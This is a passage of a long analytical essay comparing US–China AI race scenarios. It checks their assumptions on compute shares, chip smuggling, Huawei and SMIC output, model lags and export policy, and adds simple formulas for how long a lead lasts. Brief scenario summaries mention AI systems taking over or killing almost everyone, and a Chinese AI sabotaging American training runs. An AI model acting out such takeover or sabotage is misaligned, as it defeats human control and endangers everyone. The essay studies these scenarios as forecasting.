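Plan B is the closest to Aschenbrenner's Project. The president merges the staff, algorithms and compute of the major American companies into one programme under his ultimate control, and invites other countries to join a US-led coalition. Those countries ask how they could check that America is following its own rules, but get no satisfactory answer because Washington won't admit foreign inspectors. Cyberattacks on China lead to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president must choose between handing power to AI systems and escalating towards war.

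In Plan C, the same refusal to admit inspectors prevents an agreement with China. The leading American company pauses, its competitors start to catch up, and the companies persuade the president that they can use 20% of their compute for safety and still move faster than China. From there, the scenario follows the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Hamamoto reports that the group considers this better than racing but still bad, because a few months is too little time for safety teams to do their work.

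The short versions don't settle who would win. Their writer explained on LessWrong that he had made them less detailed than the main story and left the endings ambiguous. The takeoff lengths do suggest how much China's industry could matter. An industrial base that doubles every year grows twofold during the takeoff in Plan D, four- to eightfold in Plan B and 64-fold in Plan A. In a one-year race, a country with more factories would therefore gain very little from them.

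One reader of the announcement thought the group had missed the most likely American response. He argued that a government that believed in superintelligence would never leave it to private companies and could take them over under the Defense Production Act. Plan B comes close to this, though the act would be a weak basis for a takeover, as it would be in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. His political point is harder to dismiss, because Plan A asks the government to leave AI in private hands while treating it as dangerous enough to need Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

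### Could the two governments agree to this?

The group itself thinks Plan A is unlikely. Five of its authors put the chance at 3% to 15%, and Rodriguez and Cox report 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens, and overall, he expects that people won't solve the safety problems in time.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that AI 2040 confuses a shared fear with a bargain that both sides would accept. The deal would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington would be least likely to grant. A deal that kept America clearly ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Monitoring could show whether a country was keeping its promises, but it couldn't give that country a reason to keep them as power shifted.

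Friedman also thinks the scenario gives each country the other's strengths. China becomes as open to auditors as an American company, and the United States suddenly directs its industry as China can, although companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending and the Senate must approve treaties. He points out that, by the group's own assessment, important work on verification is behind schedule or has not started. Plan A needs the agreement to last eleven years, but the group estimates a 48% chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten, a risk of about 6% a year.

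His objection about Taiwan is especially strong. He says the scenario treats Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as side issues, when each has its own interests and could demand concessions for joining. Alexander's explanation supports this objection, since it describes the places outside the United States and China that make advanced chips as "client states kept on very short leashes". Joint control of new chips would also put Chinese auditors inside factories on an island that China claims, and Taiwan's government could reasonably fear those auditors more than superintelligence.

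Friedman is equally doubtful about Canada and Mongolia, which would have to accept valuable data centres that two great powers were prepared to destroy. Weapons that survive a first strike make nuclear deterrence stable, whereas a data centre within the enemy's reach might tempt its owner to act early, or the enemy to seize it during a false alarm. The LessWrong author adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

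On LessWrong, one of the scenario's authors defended its lack of fixed procedures for settling disputes. He said the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He considered public research plus the threat of compute destruction an improvement on the present, even if governments had to handle disputes case by case. He didn't explain why either government would expose so much of its economy before knowing the procedures.

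In his interview, Kokotajlo partly answers the political objections. He compares Plan A to the constant coordination between American and Soviet officials during the Second World War, when the two governments still spied on each other, rather than to a one-time treaty. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Since Chinese companies learn much of what they know from American ones, he expects a slowdown in America to slow China as well. This approach is closer to Friedman's preference for limited, reversible steps than to the grand bargain of 2029. It would also mean giving up some of the American lead before getting anything from China in return.

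### Magnets, motors and compute

Neither Anthropic nor the AI Futures Project says much about the materials that robots need. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), an August report from the research firm Rhodium Group, criticizes American policy for concentrating on semiconductors, advanced models and cloud services, where the United States is strong. The firm expects China to become the default supplier for AI in machines and connected industries, particularly in developing countries that want to manufacture more. It also warns that China controls magnets and batteries used in industrial robots and humanoids. This makes Anthropic's proposals look riskier, because China could respond to tighter chip controls by withholding parts that American robot makers can't yet replace.

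Ryan Fedasiuk's report *Voltcraft* (2026) starts instead from compute, which it treats as the basis of industrial competition. The two ideas are compatible, since a robot needs both motors and a computer. If each of the 200 million Chinese robots in Dean's story needed a tenth of an H100e to run its software, together they would need 20 million H100e, almost seven times the stock that *AI 2027* projected for China in mid-2026. At a thousandth of an H100e each, they would need only 200,000, and chip controls would hardly limit their deployment.

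## How the assumed numbers compare with measurements up to late 2026

Researchers can check many of the scenarios' inputs against counts of chips, data centres and model releases. Robots are the simplest input to check. China still has about five times as many industrial robots as the United States, the ratio Dean assumed for 2032. Compute is harder to measure. Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they have, smugglers hide theirs, and analysts disagree about whether to count the chips a country owns, those on its territory or those its companies use.

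### Why estimates of China's share run from 5% to 15%

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts each chip under the company that owns it, not the one that rents it, so the 5% leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent from foreign owners. It also leaves out smuggled chips.

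ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every chip Chinese companies can use, including smuggled and rented ones, and reaches 2.8 million H100e. The last column compares each source's figure with Epoch AI's world total of 20 million.

| Chips available to China | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 2.3% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 4.5% |
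| Smuggled | 452,000 | 2.3% |
| Rented in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 5.1% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 14% |

Legally imported and Chinese-made chips come to about 7%, a little more than Epoch AI's ownership figure, partly because Epoch AI counts Huawei but not smaller Chinese chipmakers such as Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon. Smuggled chips bring the total to 9%, close to the 10% that Epoch AI later estimated from customs records and Chinese production. The total reaches 14% only when rented chips are included.

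AI 2027's 15% is therefore a reasonable estimate of what Chinese companies can use, which is what Dean was trying to measure. For the chips the Chinese government could gather into one project, 15% is too high and 9% or 10% is better, because the government can't move servers out of a rented data centre in Malaysia and the United States could stop the rentals. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel. One reader replied that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

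The rented chips are also the least certain part of the count, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. A second ChinaTalk article also estimated a total of about 2.8 million, based on the compute that Chinese models would need, but ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten. As another check, a reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit calculations, in which an H100 performs at about one petaflop, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, slightly below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

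*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older count, exactly matches the AI Futures Project's split, with the United States holding 75% and China 15% of the total performance in a dataset of large AI clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026), using cluster data from Epoch AI, warns that the Chinese figures are lower bounds, since they include only systems that researchers could verify. China's share could still be below 15%, because researchers may have missed American clusters too.

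China's share of world compute also depends on the unit. *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts it at about 5% in H100e but 11.5% in gigawatts, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. Those two shares imply that a Chinese H100e draws about 2.5 times as much power as one elsewhere, close to the efficiency gap that Patel and colleagues found in Huawei's CloudMatrix. *Europe 2031* forecasts that China's share in gigawatts will reach 15% by 2031, which would be only about 7% in H100e if the efficiency gap stayed the same.

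AI 2027 projected that China would reach 3 million H100e in mid-2026, or 12% of the world total. By ChinaTalk's count, China could have come close to that number, but the world total has grown faster than Dean forecast. He expected 40 million H100e at the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will make 23 million in 2026, which would take the total to at least 43 million before counting Google's and Amazon's chips. In *AI chips*, Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. That is about as much compute as China had on its own territory at the end of 2025.

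### How researchers estimate smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips smuggled into China through 2025 amounted to 660,000 H100e, about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's AI compute.

The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from cases in which prosecutors or journalists allege that chips left the legal supply chain, which add up to almost 300,000 H100e. Two cases account for most of that total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent it on to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Courts have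 not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI lowers the total because some allegations may be false or overstated, then scales it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000 H100e.

The other calculation starts from the Chinese grey market, where selling banned chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors that reporters have found by the volume each might sell, and gets about 700,000. The two results overlap, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because both depend on guesses about unobserved activity. For example, if investigators detect 10% of smuggling, the total is far higher than if they detect 80%.

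Trade records are evidence of a large flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024-25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Documented purchases inside China are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

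AI 2027 was about right on smuggling. It assumed that China would smuggle in 450,000 H100e in the year to mid-2026, and Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 480,000.

### The largest American projects

The AI Futures Project expected the leading American company to hold 15-20% of world compute by 2027. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 10-15% at the end of 2025. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e. The range is wide because nobody knows how many of the world's 20 million H100e were running. If chips take three months to install after sale, 16 million were running and OpenAI had 11% of them. If they take six months, 12 million were running and OpenAI had 14%.

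Google owns far more, about a quarter of the world's compute, but it rents out much of this and uses some for search and advertising. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind gets slightly under half of Google's compute. Anthropic probably had more than a million H100e, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together with Meta's AI lab, these companies probably used less than half of the world's compute.

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, faster than the 3.4-fold growth Dean forecast for the leading company. The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. If both rates held for two more years, OpenAI would have 18-27% of the world total at the end of 2027, a little above the AI Futures Project's range. Epoch AI doubts that the largest companies could outgrow the world's stock for much longer, because they would run out of other users' chips to absorb and would have to wait for factories to make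 more.

Some consolidation is already happening through contracts. In 2026 Anthropic, which needed chips, agreed to pay a competitor up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. In AI 2027, the government instead orders compute moved from weaker companies to the strongest one.

### A Chinese site of 81,000 H100e

No publicly known site in China resembles the Centralized Development Zone in AI 2027, which has 2 million H100e and 2 gigawatts by February 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts in August 2026. That is 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

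Horinger draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, twice what AI 2027 assumed for its zone, and cost Huawei about $79,000 per H100e. At those rates, a national site with 2 million H100e of Huawei chips would need more than 4 gigawatts and cost nearly $160 billion.

Epoch AI estimates Horinger's size partly from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment, so it might also spot a much larger site. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of the outer shell to full operation, so a zone on AI 2027's schedule should have been visibly under construction since about early 2025. Analysts might still miss a project spread over many ordinary data centres, and satellite pictures can't show whose models a building is running.

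Available evidence suggests that China's compute is scattered among many companies. In July 2025 Epoch AI described an industry of dozens of competing developers that used much of their compute to serve customers. Chinese state media called this competition the "Hundred Model War", and the head of Baidu complained that the country had too many language models and too few applications.

If the Chinese government pooled two thirds of the 9-10% of world compute inside China, it would have 6-7%. OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 was 1.5 to 2.5 times as large, which roughly matches the AI Futures Project's forecast of 1.5 to 2. AI 2027 therefore got the size of the gap between the two pooled projects about right, but China hasn't started pooling its compute.

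### How many months behind are Chinese models?

AI 2027 assumed that Chinese models lagged US models by 3 to 6 months. The closest measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which their developers keep private. They are relevant because Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models. Researchers measure how long ago a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's test score.

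Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The gap in scores is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* findings put the hacking lag at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

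These figures may understate how far China trails. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's four-month gap would then be nearly eight months. The analysis also notes a possible error in the other direction, because private testers often use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and poor hosting can lower a model's score.

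In a joint test, UK AISI and CAISI, an American government testing centre, also found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, was significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models.

The lag measured on tests of released models fits AI 2027, in which DeepCent is six months behind in mid-2026. However, it leaves out several things that matter in the scenarios. Companies can keep better models for their own use, and a Chinese company that matched an American model would still have fewer chips to run copies of it.

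Chinese companies have stayed surprisingly close without the pooling that the scenario describes. At Amodei's rate of progress, a lag of 4 to 7 months corresponds to a 1.6- to 2.2-fold difference in compute, but the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. Published research and distillation, which Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using on a large scale, could explain much of the discrepancy. If so, the lag could grow quickly once American companies stopped selling access to their best models, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027.

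### Huawei's output and its memory shortage

Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025). Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Within Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's output is at most 6% of Nvidia's in computing power.

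These counts help to check a footnote in AI 2027, which gave China 2 million new 910Cs in the year to mid-2026 but only 800,000 H100e from them. Huawei made well under 2 million finished chips in that period. The 800,000 H100e figure is close, since Huawei's output was about 550,000 H100e in 2025 at ChinaTalk's conversion rates and is rising towards 880,000.

The 2026 figure depends heavily on memory that China didn't make. Epoch AI breaks it down this way:

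| Huawei chips in 2026 | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory that Chinese factories can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's 2028 output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's if measured by memory bandwidth, which limits many of the tasks in running a model.

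Chinese memory factories should grow quickly after that. In an optimistic case, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, which is 12-18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Dean's 2032 story had China making half as much AI compute as the Western supply chain by early 2031. Other Chinese chipmakers make less than a quarter of Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's figures, too little to close the gap between Epoch AI's estimate and Dean's.

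Counting H100e also overstates Huawei's usable compute, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia. Huawei is trying to compensate by connecting more chips. It plans to sell a system of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026, though distant chips will have to communicate over shared links that may become congested.

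### SMIC and Chinese lithography

SMIC's best 7-nanometre process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should be about 20% denser, and Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nanometres before the end of the decade. In 2025 fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips reportedly worked, compared with about 90% at TSMC.

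Progress beyond that depends on China's own machines. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a Chinese-made DUV machine. That is a step towards the 7-nanometre mass production on Chinese DUV tools that Dean forecasts by late 2027, but testing one machine is far from equipping a factory.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI expects advanced Chinese lithography to arrive after 2030. Mass production usually starts years after the first working chips, so even Dean's date of early 2031 for EUV mass production looks early.

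### American chips for China

US export policy could change China's compute more than anything else in the near term. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip with the H100's processing power and more memory, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. They would also more than double the compute inside the country. The actual number has been much smaller, at about 250,000 H200s made for China, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP says Nvidia then reportedly moved production to its newer Vera Rubin chips to meet American demand. If China received all 250,000, its stock of compute would grow by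 about an eighth.

IFP opposes the sales. It argues that the United States loses more computing power than China gains from each H200, because the same factories could have made a more powerful chip for an American buyer. The argument holds while factories are full, and the shift to Vera Rubin suggests they are.

AI 2027 expected legal imports to add 250,000 H100e in the year to mid-2026, mainly Nvidia's H20. H20 sales stopped in April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence. The US government relented in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports. H200s might have filled the gap, but in spring 2026 ChinaTalk still described Chinese orders for them as stuck with regulators.

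### What the two governments have done to AI companies

There is no public sign that either government has merged its AI companies or taken one over. The US government has used purchasing, trade rules and prosecutions instead.

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the law used to pool compute in AI 2027, and then labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the label in court. In AI 2027, the government also gains power over OpenBrain through a defence contract, but OpenBrain cooperates. The dispute suggests that a real company might resist publicly, which would make the scenario's transfer of data centres within weeks less likely.

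The Chinese government has mostly steered what companies buy. It restricted imports of the H20 and has urged companies to use Chinese chips, a push similar to the one at the start of Dean's story. During 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China.

These actions bear on whether Beijing is racing to AGI or mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, as Transformer argues. Turning away Nvidia chips makes little sense for a government that expects the race to end in 2027 or 2028, because it would be giving up compute when compute matters most. Refusing the chips makes more sense for a government that expects a long contest and wants to stop depending on American suppliers, whether or not its goal is AGI.

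Company behaviour also fits the second view, though less clearly. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips to run models and keep their Nvidia chips for training, and Huawei has concentrated on running models for customers. But companies short of good training chips might do this even if they badly wanted to build AGI. China's six leading AI firms also earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so a Chinese project as large as those in the scenarios would probably need state funding.

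### How fast is AI moving compared with AI 2027?

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project found that, on the measures it could quantify, AI progress in 2025 moved at about 65% of the pace in its own scenario. If that pace continued from the scenario's publication in April 2025, the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence around May 2029 instead of December 2027.

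Part of the shortfall comes from a mistaken starting point. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, because it published before METR, which tests AI systems, found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. By late 2025 the speed-up was about what the project had believed it was at the start of the year. The project thinks the grade is arguably too harsh, because a forecast can start too high and still get the rate of increase right.

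A delay of one to one and a half years would move the intelligence explosion into 2028 and 2029. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chip production to be limited in those years because its supply of foreign memory will have run out and Chinese memory factories will still be expanding, so the delay alone would not give China many more chips.

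## Which assumptions decide the winner

The scenarios and essays differ on who wins largely because they assume different dates. In the table, the compute gap is US AI compute divided by China's.

| Document | Compute gap | AI research automated | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | Control of the leading project | Robots in large numbers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | no count; Chinese chips 2-3 times worse for the money | 2028 or 2029 | about a year | government-led joint venture | mostly the 2030s | US wins if it guards its secrets |
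| AI 2027, race ending | 7 between countries, 2 between largest projects | August 2027 | 9 months | company and officials together | 2028 | AI kills almost everyone |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | 5 between largest projects, after US pooling | August 2027 | 13 months | company and officials together | 2028 | US-led world government |
| Anthropic | 11 with tighter export controls | transformative AI by 2028 | not given | private companies | not covered | US 12-24 months ahead, or a near tie |
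| Dean, fast branch | about 2 | February 2033 | 8 months | one company | by 2032 | US leads, then AI takes over |
| Dean, slow branch | about 1 in yearly chip output | late 2034 | 2.5 years | Chinese state | by 2032 | China wins |
| Android Dreams | no figure | no date; human-level AI on computers in 2029 | more than 16 years | companies | 2031-45 | neither country wins |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | US ahead in 2029, no fixed ratio | AI matches top experts in 2035 | about 6 years to AI able to take over | companies under joint inspection | 2032 | both countries slow down |

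Amodei's essays and *Superintelligence Strategy* give too few dates to fill a row. In the other forecasts, the American compute lead is largest where advanced AI arrives earliest, and China has a large robot economy before superintelligence only in the scenarios that reach the 2030s. Two short formulas, which don't appear in any of the documents, help show how much these dates matter.

### How long a compute gap lasts

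Suppose the United States has *G* times as much compute as China, and the gap shrinks by a factor of *r* every year. After *T* years the gap is *G*/*r*^*T*. It closes when

*T* = ln *G* / ln *r*

| Gap at the start | Years to close if it shrinks 1.15-fold a year | 1.31-fold a year | 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 16.5 | 8.5 | 5.7 |

In Dean's story, China's chip output gains on the West's at the middle rate, which closes a fivefold gap in six years.

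The AI Futures Project expects a roughly twofold gap between the largest single projects once China has pooled two thirds of its compute. That gap would close in 2.6 years. Pooling is thus equivalent to more than three years of Chinese progress in chipmaking at Dean's rate, and a government could pool compute much faster than it could build new lithography machines.

The formula works for yearly chip output or for the stock of chips, but the two gaps close at different times. If the countries' yearly outputs become equal, the country that used to make more still has more chips. The gap could also widen. In the forecast of Huawei's output that Anthropic cites, the gap doubles in a year, so *r* is 0.5.

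### How long a head start must be

Suppose both countries' robot economies double every *D* months once their AI can run them, and China's is *K* times larger at the start. The United States gets the necessary AI *L* months before China. It needs *D* log₂ *K* months to grow to China's size, so it is ahead when China starts only if

*L* > *D* log₂ *K*

The right value of *K* depends on which part of industry matters most.

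| China's starting advantage | Lead needed if doubling takes 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (manufacturing value added) | 9 months | 5 months | 2.3 months | 0.8 months |
| 3 (car production) | 19 months | 10 months | 5 months | 1.6 months |
| 5 (industrial robots) | 28 months | 14 months | 7 months | 2.3 months |
| 12 (steel) | 43 months | 22 months | 11 months | 3.6 months |

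The AI Futures Project put the American lead at 3 to 6 months. If China starts with five times as many robots and the American stock doubles every year, the American stock would grow by only 19% to 41% during that lead, and China would still have 3.5 to 4.2 times as many robots. Even the two-year lead Aschenbrenner hoped for would fall slightly short, because the American stock would grow fourfold and reach four fifths of China's.

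A three-month lead offsets a fivefold disadvantage if the American robot economy doubles every month, because it grows eightfold during the lead. The break-even doubling time is 1.3 to 2.6 months for leads of 3 to 6 months, and about 10 months for a two-year lead. Binder and Forethought both put the early doubling time at around a year, so a lead of a few months would matter little at first.

The choice of *K* changes the answer almost as much as the doubling time does. If manufacturing value added is the right measure, a two-year lead is more than enough at yearly doubling. But value added understates the physical volume of Chinese production, and the robot count overstates China's advantage because today's robots do narrow work. A *K* between 1.7 and 5 seems reasonable. At yearly doubling, that makes a two-year lead roughly sufficient and a six-month lead insufficient.

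The formula leaves out several things that could change the result:

- Robots need compute. If chips run short before robots do, the country with more chips can operate more machines. In that case a fivefold lead in robots would be of little use to China.
- Growth rates can differ. Suppose the United States leads by six months, and better designs let its robot economy double every 6 months while China's takes 12. Starting with a fifth of China's robots, it would overtake China 16 months after China started. If China built faster because it waived permits sooner, the United States might never catch up.
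- China could steal factory designs. A six-month lead is worth only three months if China obtains working designs halfway through and has AI or engineers good enough to use them.
- Sabotage can lengthen a lead. American cyberattacks slow Chinese AI progress by 40% in the slowdown ending of AI 2027. At that rate, six months of remaining Chinese work would take ten. Attacks on factories would also change *K*, and both countries could carry them out.

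### Changing one assumption at a time

A reader can use the formulas and the stories' own growth rates to change one assumption and keep the others. The United States leads in both endings of AI 2027, though in the race ending it loses control of its AI. In Dean's story, the United States leads in one branch and China in another.

| Assumption | AI 2027, US in front | Dean's fast branch, US in front | Dean's slow branch, China wins |
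|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival date | a three-year delay removes the lead if US compute stays divided | a three-year delay removes the lead in chips | arriving five years earlier removes China's compute advantage |
| Takeoff speed | five times slower removes the lead | more than about a year favours China | less than a year favours the US |
| Robot doubling time | doesn't change who has the best AI | no effect | a year instead of a month makes victory much slower |
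| Leakage | one more theft isn't enough | one theft could put China in front | little effect |
| Taiwan | losing it in 2027 keeps the ratio about the same | losing it in 2031 could put China in front | without a blockade, China's lead is smaller |

**Arrival date.** The AI Futures Project expects the lead to shrink to near zero by 2030 if export controls stay weak. Under the compute formula, if the gap between the largest projects is 1.5- to 2-fold at the end of 2027 and then shrinks at Dean's rate, it closes between mid-2029 and mid-2030. Pooling American compute, as in the slowdown ending, would restore a fivefold gap and postpone parity until the end of 2033. Real AI progress seems to be one to one and a half years behind the scenario, and that delay would narrow the American lead without ending it.

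In Dean's story, the West still has almost twice as many chips as China in January 2033. At his growth rates the two stocks become equal around the start of 2036, so three years is again enough to remove the American advantage. If the superhuman coder instead arrived in January 2028, a takeoff of two and a half years would end in mid-2030, when the West would have about 3.5 times as many chips as China. A Chinese project with two thirds of China's chips would then roughly match the leading American company instead of passing it.

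**Takeoff speed.** At the slow end of the AI Futures Project's range, takeoff would last 45 months instead of nine, and superintelligence would arrive in December 2030. The group expected almost no American lead at that point if controls were weak. If takeoff lasted less than two months, DeepCent's two-month lag would be longer than the takeoff.

Dean's result is more sensitive to takeoff speed, because China's chip output reaches the Western level only about a year after the superhuman coder arrives. His fast branch ends four months before China catches up, and his slow branch ends about 18 months after. A takeoff of 12 to 18 months would give neither country an obvious advantage in compute.

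In AI 2027's race ending, the value of the three-month American lead depends on the robot doubling time. With yearly doubling, American designs would have to get about 2.5 times as much out of each factory to offset China's threefold advantage in car production. With monthly doubling, the lead alone would be enough. The doubling time affects how much each country can bargain for or build, but AI kills almost everyone in this ending either way.

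In Dean's slow branch, China gets superintelligence four months before the United States would have. In that time, its robots multiply by 16 if they double every month, but grow by only 26% if they double every year. With the slower growth, China would struggle to build a missile defence covering the whole country before the United States had a superintelligence too. However, the Chinese system also sabotages American training runs, which takes no robots. If the sabotage worked, China could still win, but it would have to deter or survive an American attack for much longer.

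In AI 2027, DeepCent is working at about half OpenBrain's pace in August 2027, mainly because it has less compute. If it stole Agent-4 in September, three months before OpenBrain reaches superintelligence, it would need six months at that pace to make the same progress. It would still be three months behind, the same gap as in the story. Only repeated thefts, or one in the last weeks before superintelligence, would remove the American lead.

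A single theft could matter much more in Dean's fast branch. China can't easily repeat SuperCoder-1's long training run on user data, but SuperCoder-1 and its successors produce algorithms that need about a thousandth as much data, so a stolen recipe would remove that obstacle. Brain-Like-1's training run uses 100 million H100e, and China would have roughly 700 to 900 million if the leading company's 400 million are 15-20% of the world total. The leading company's two-month delay for safety work would also give China time to use the recipe.

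**Taiwan.** Dean's forecast implies that the United States will have about 28 million H100e at the start of 2027 and China about 5 million. Losing TSMC would remove more than 80% of new American chips that year, but other factories could supply up to about 8 million H100e. China would lose smuggled chips and wafers, and its own factories could add only about a million. The US lead would stay at about sixfold. The larger effect would be a delay in AI progress in both countries, which could push the intelligence explosion towards the 2030s.

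A loss in early 2031 would be more serious for the United States. If Taiwan still made 80% of Western AI chips, Western output would fall from twice China's to less than half of it, and the two stocks of chips would be about equal by January 2033. Dean instead assumes that much production has moved to the United States before the blockade in late 2034, so the blockade cuts the American supply of new chips by 40%. By June 2035, the United States would have about a tenth less compute than without the blockade, equivalent to at most three months of growth. The blockade could therefore explain much of China's four-month lead.

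### A tenfold compute lead

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander argues that the American lead is large enough that safety rules would not erase it. He divides the race into compute, models and applications. By his count the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years, or half to one model generation. Models depend mostly on compute, so the United States leads there too. China's best chance is in applications, because it is better at advanced manufacturing and its government can override objections to automation.

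Alexander describes China's plan as "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production, keep its models within one or two years of American ones through smuggling and theft, and put AI into factories, drones and weapons faster than the United States does. It could then be stronger even with somewhat worse AI. Alexander thinks the plan makes sense to China's leaders because they mostly don't believe in superintelligence.

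Alexander estimates that the safety laws under discussion would add 1-2% to the cost of training a model, which would reduce a tenfold US compute lead to about 9.8-fold. At Amodei's rate of progress, that would shorten the lead by about five days. Export policy matters far more. Alexander cites projections that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, 10 times as much with it, and less than twice as much if Nvidia could sell its advanced chips to China freely. If the two countries' total compute stocks had the same ratios, the US lead would be about 30 months, 20 months and 5 months, respectively.

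The comparison between safety rules and chip sales is convincing even if every number is off by a factor of two. The tenfold lead is weaker evidence about who wins. Other estimates put the national gap at five- to sevenfold, and the gap between the largest projects would be much smaller if China pooled its chips. Chinese models also test four to eight months behind, well short of one to two years. Alexander would explain this by saying that one country's algorithms spread quickly to the other, or that spies steal them. He also accepts that China may solve its chip shortage in the 2030s, which would leave the US less room for mistakes.

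If production doubles every year, even his one- to two-year lead would multiply American production by only two to four, which would not overcome a fivefold Chinese advantage in robots. Alexander answers that robots and drones matter little if American AI becomes superintelligent while Chinese AI is still approaching that level.

### Could superintelligence win before factories matter?

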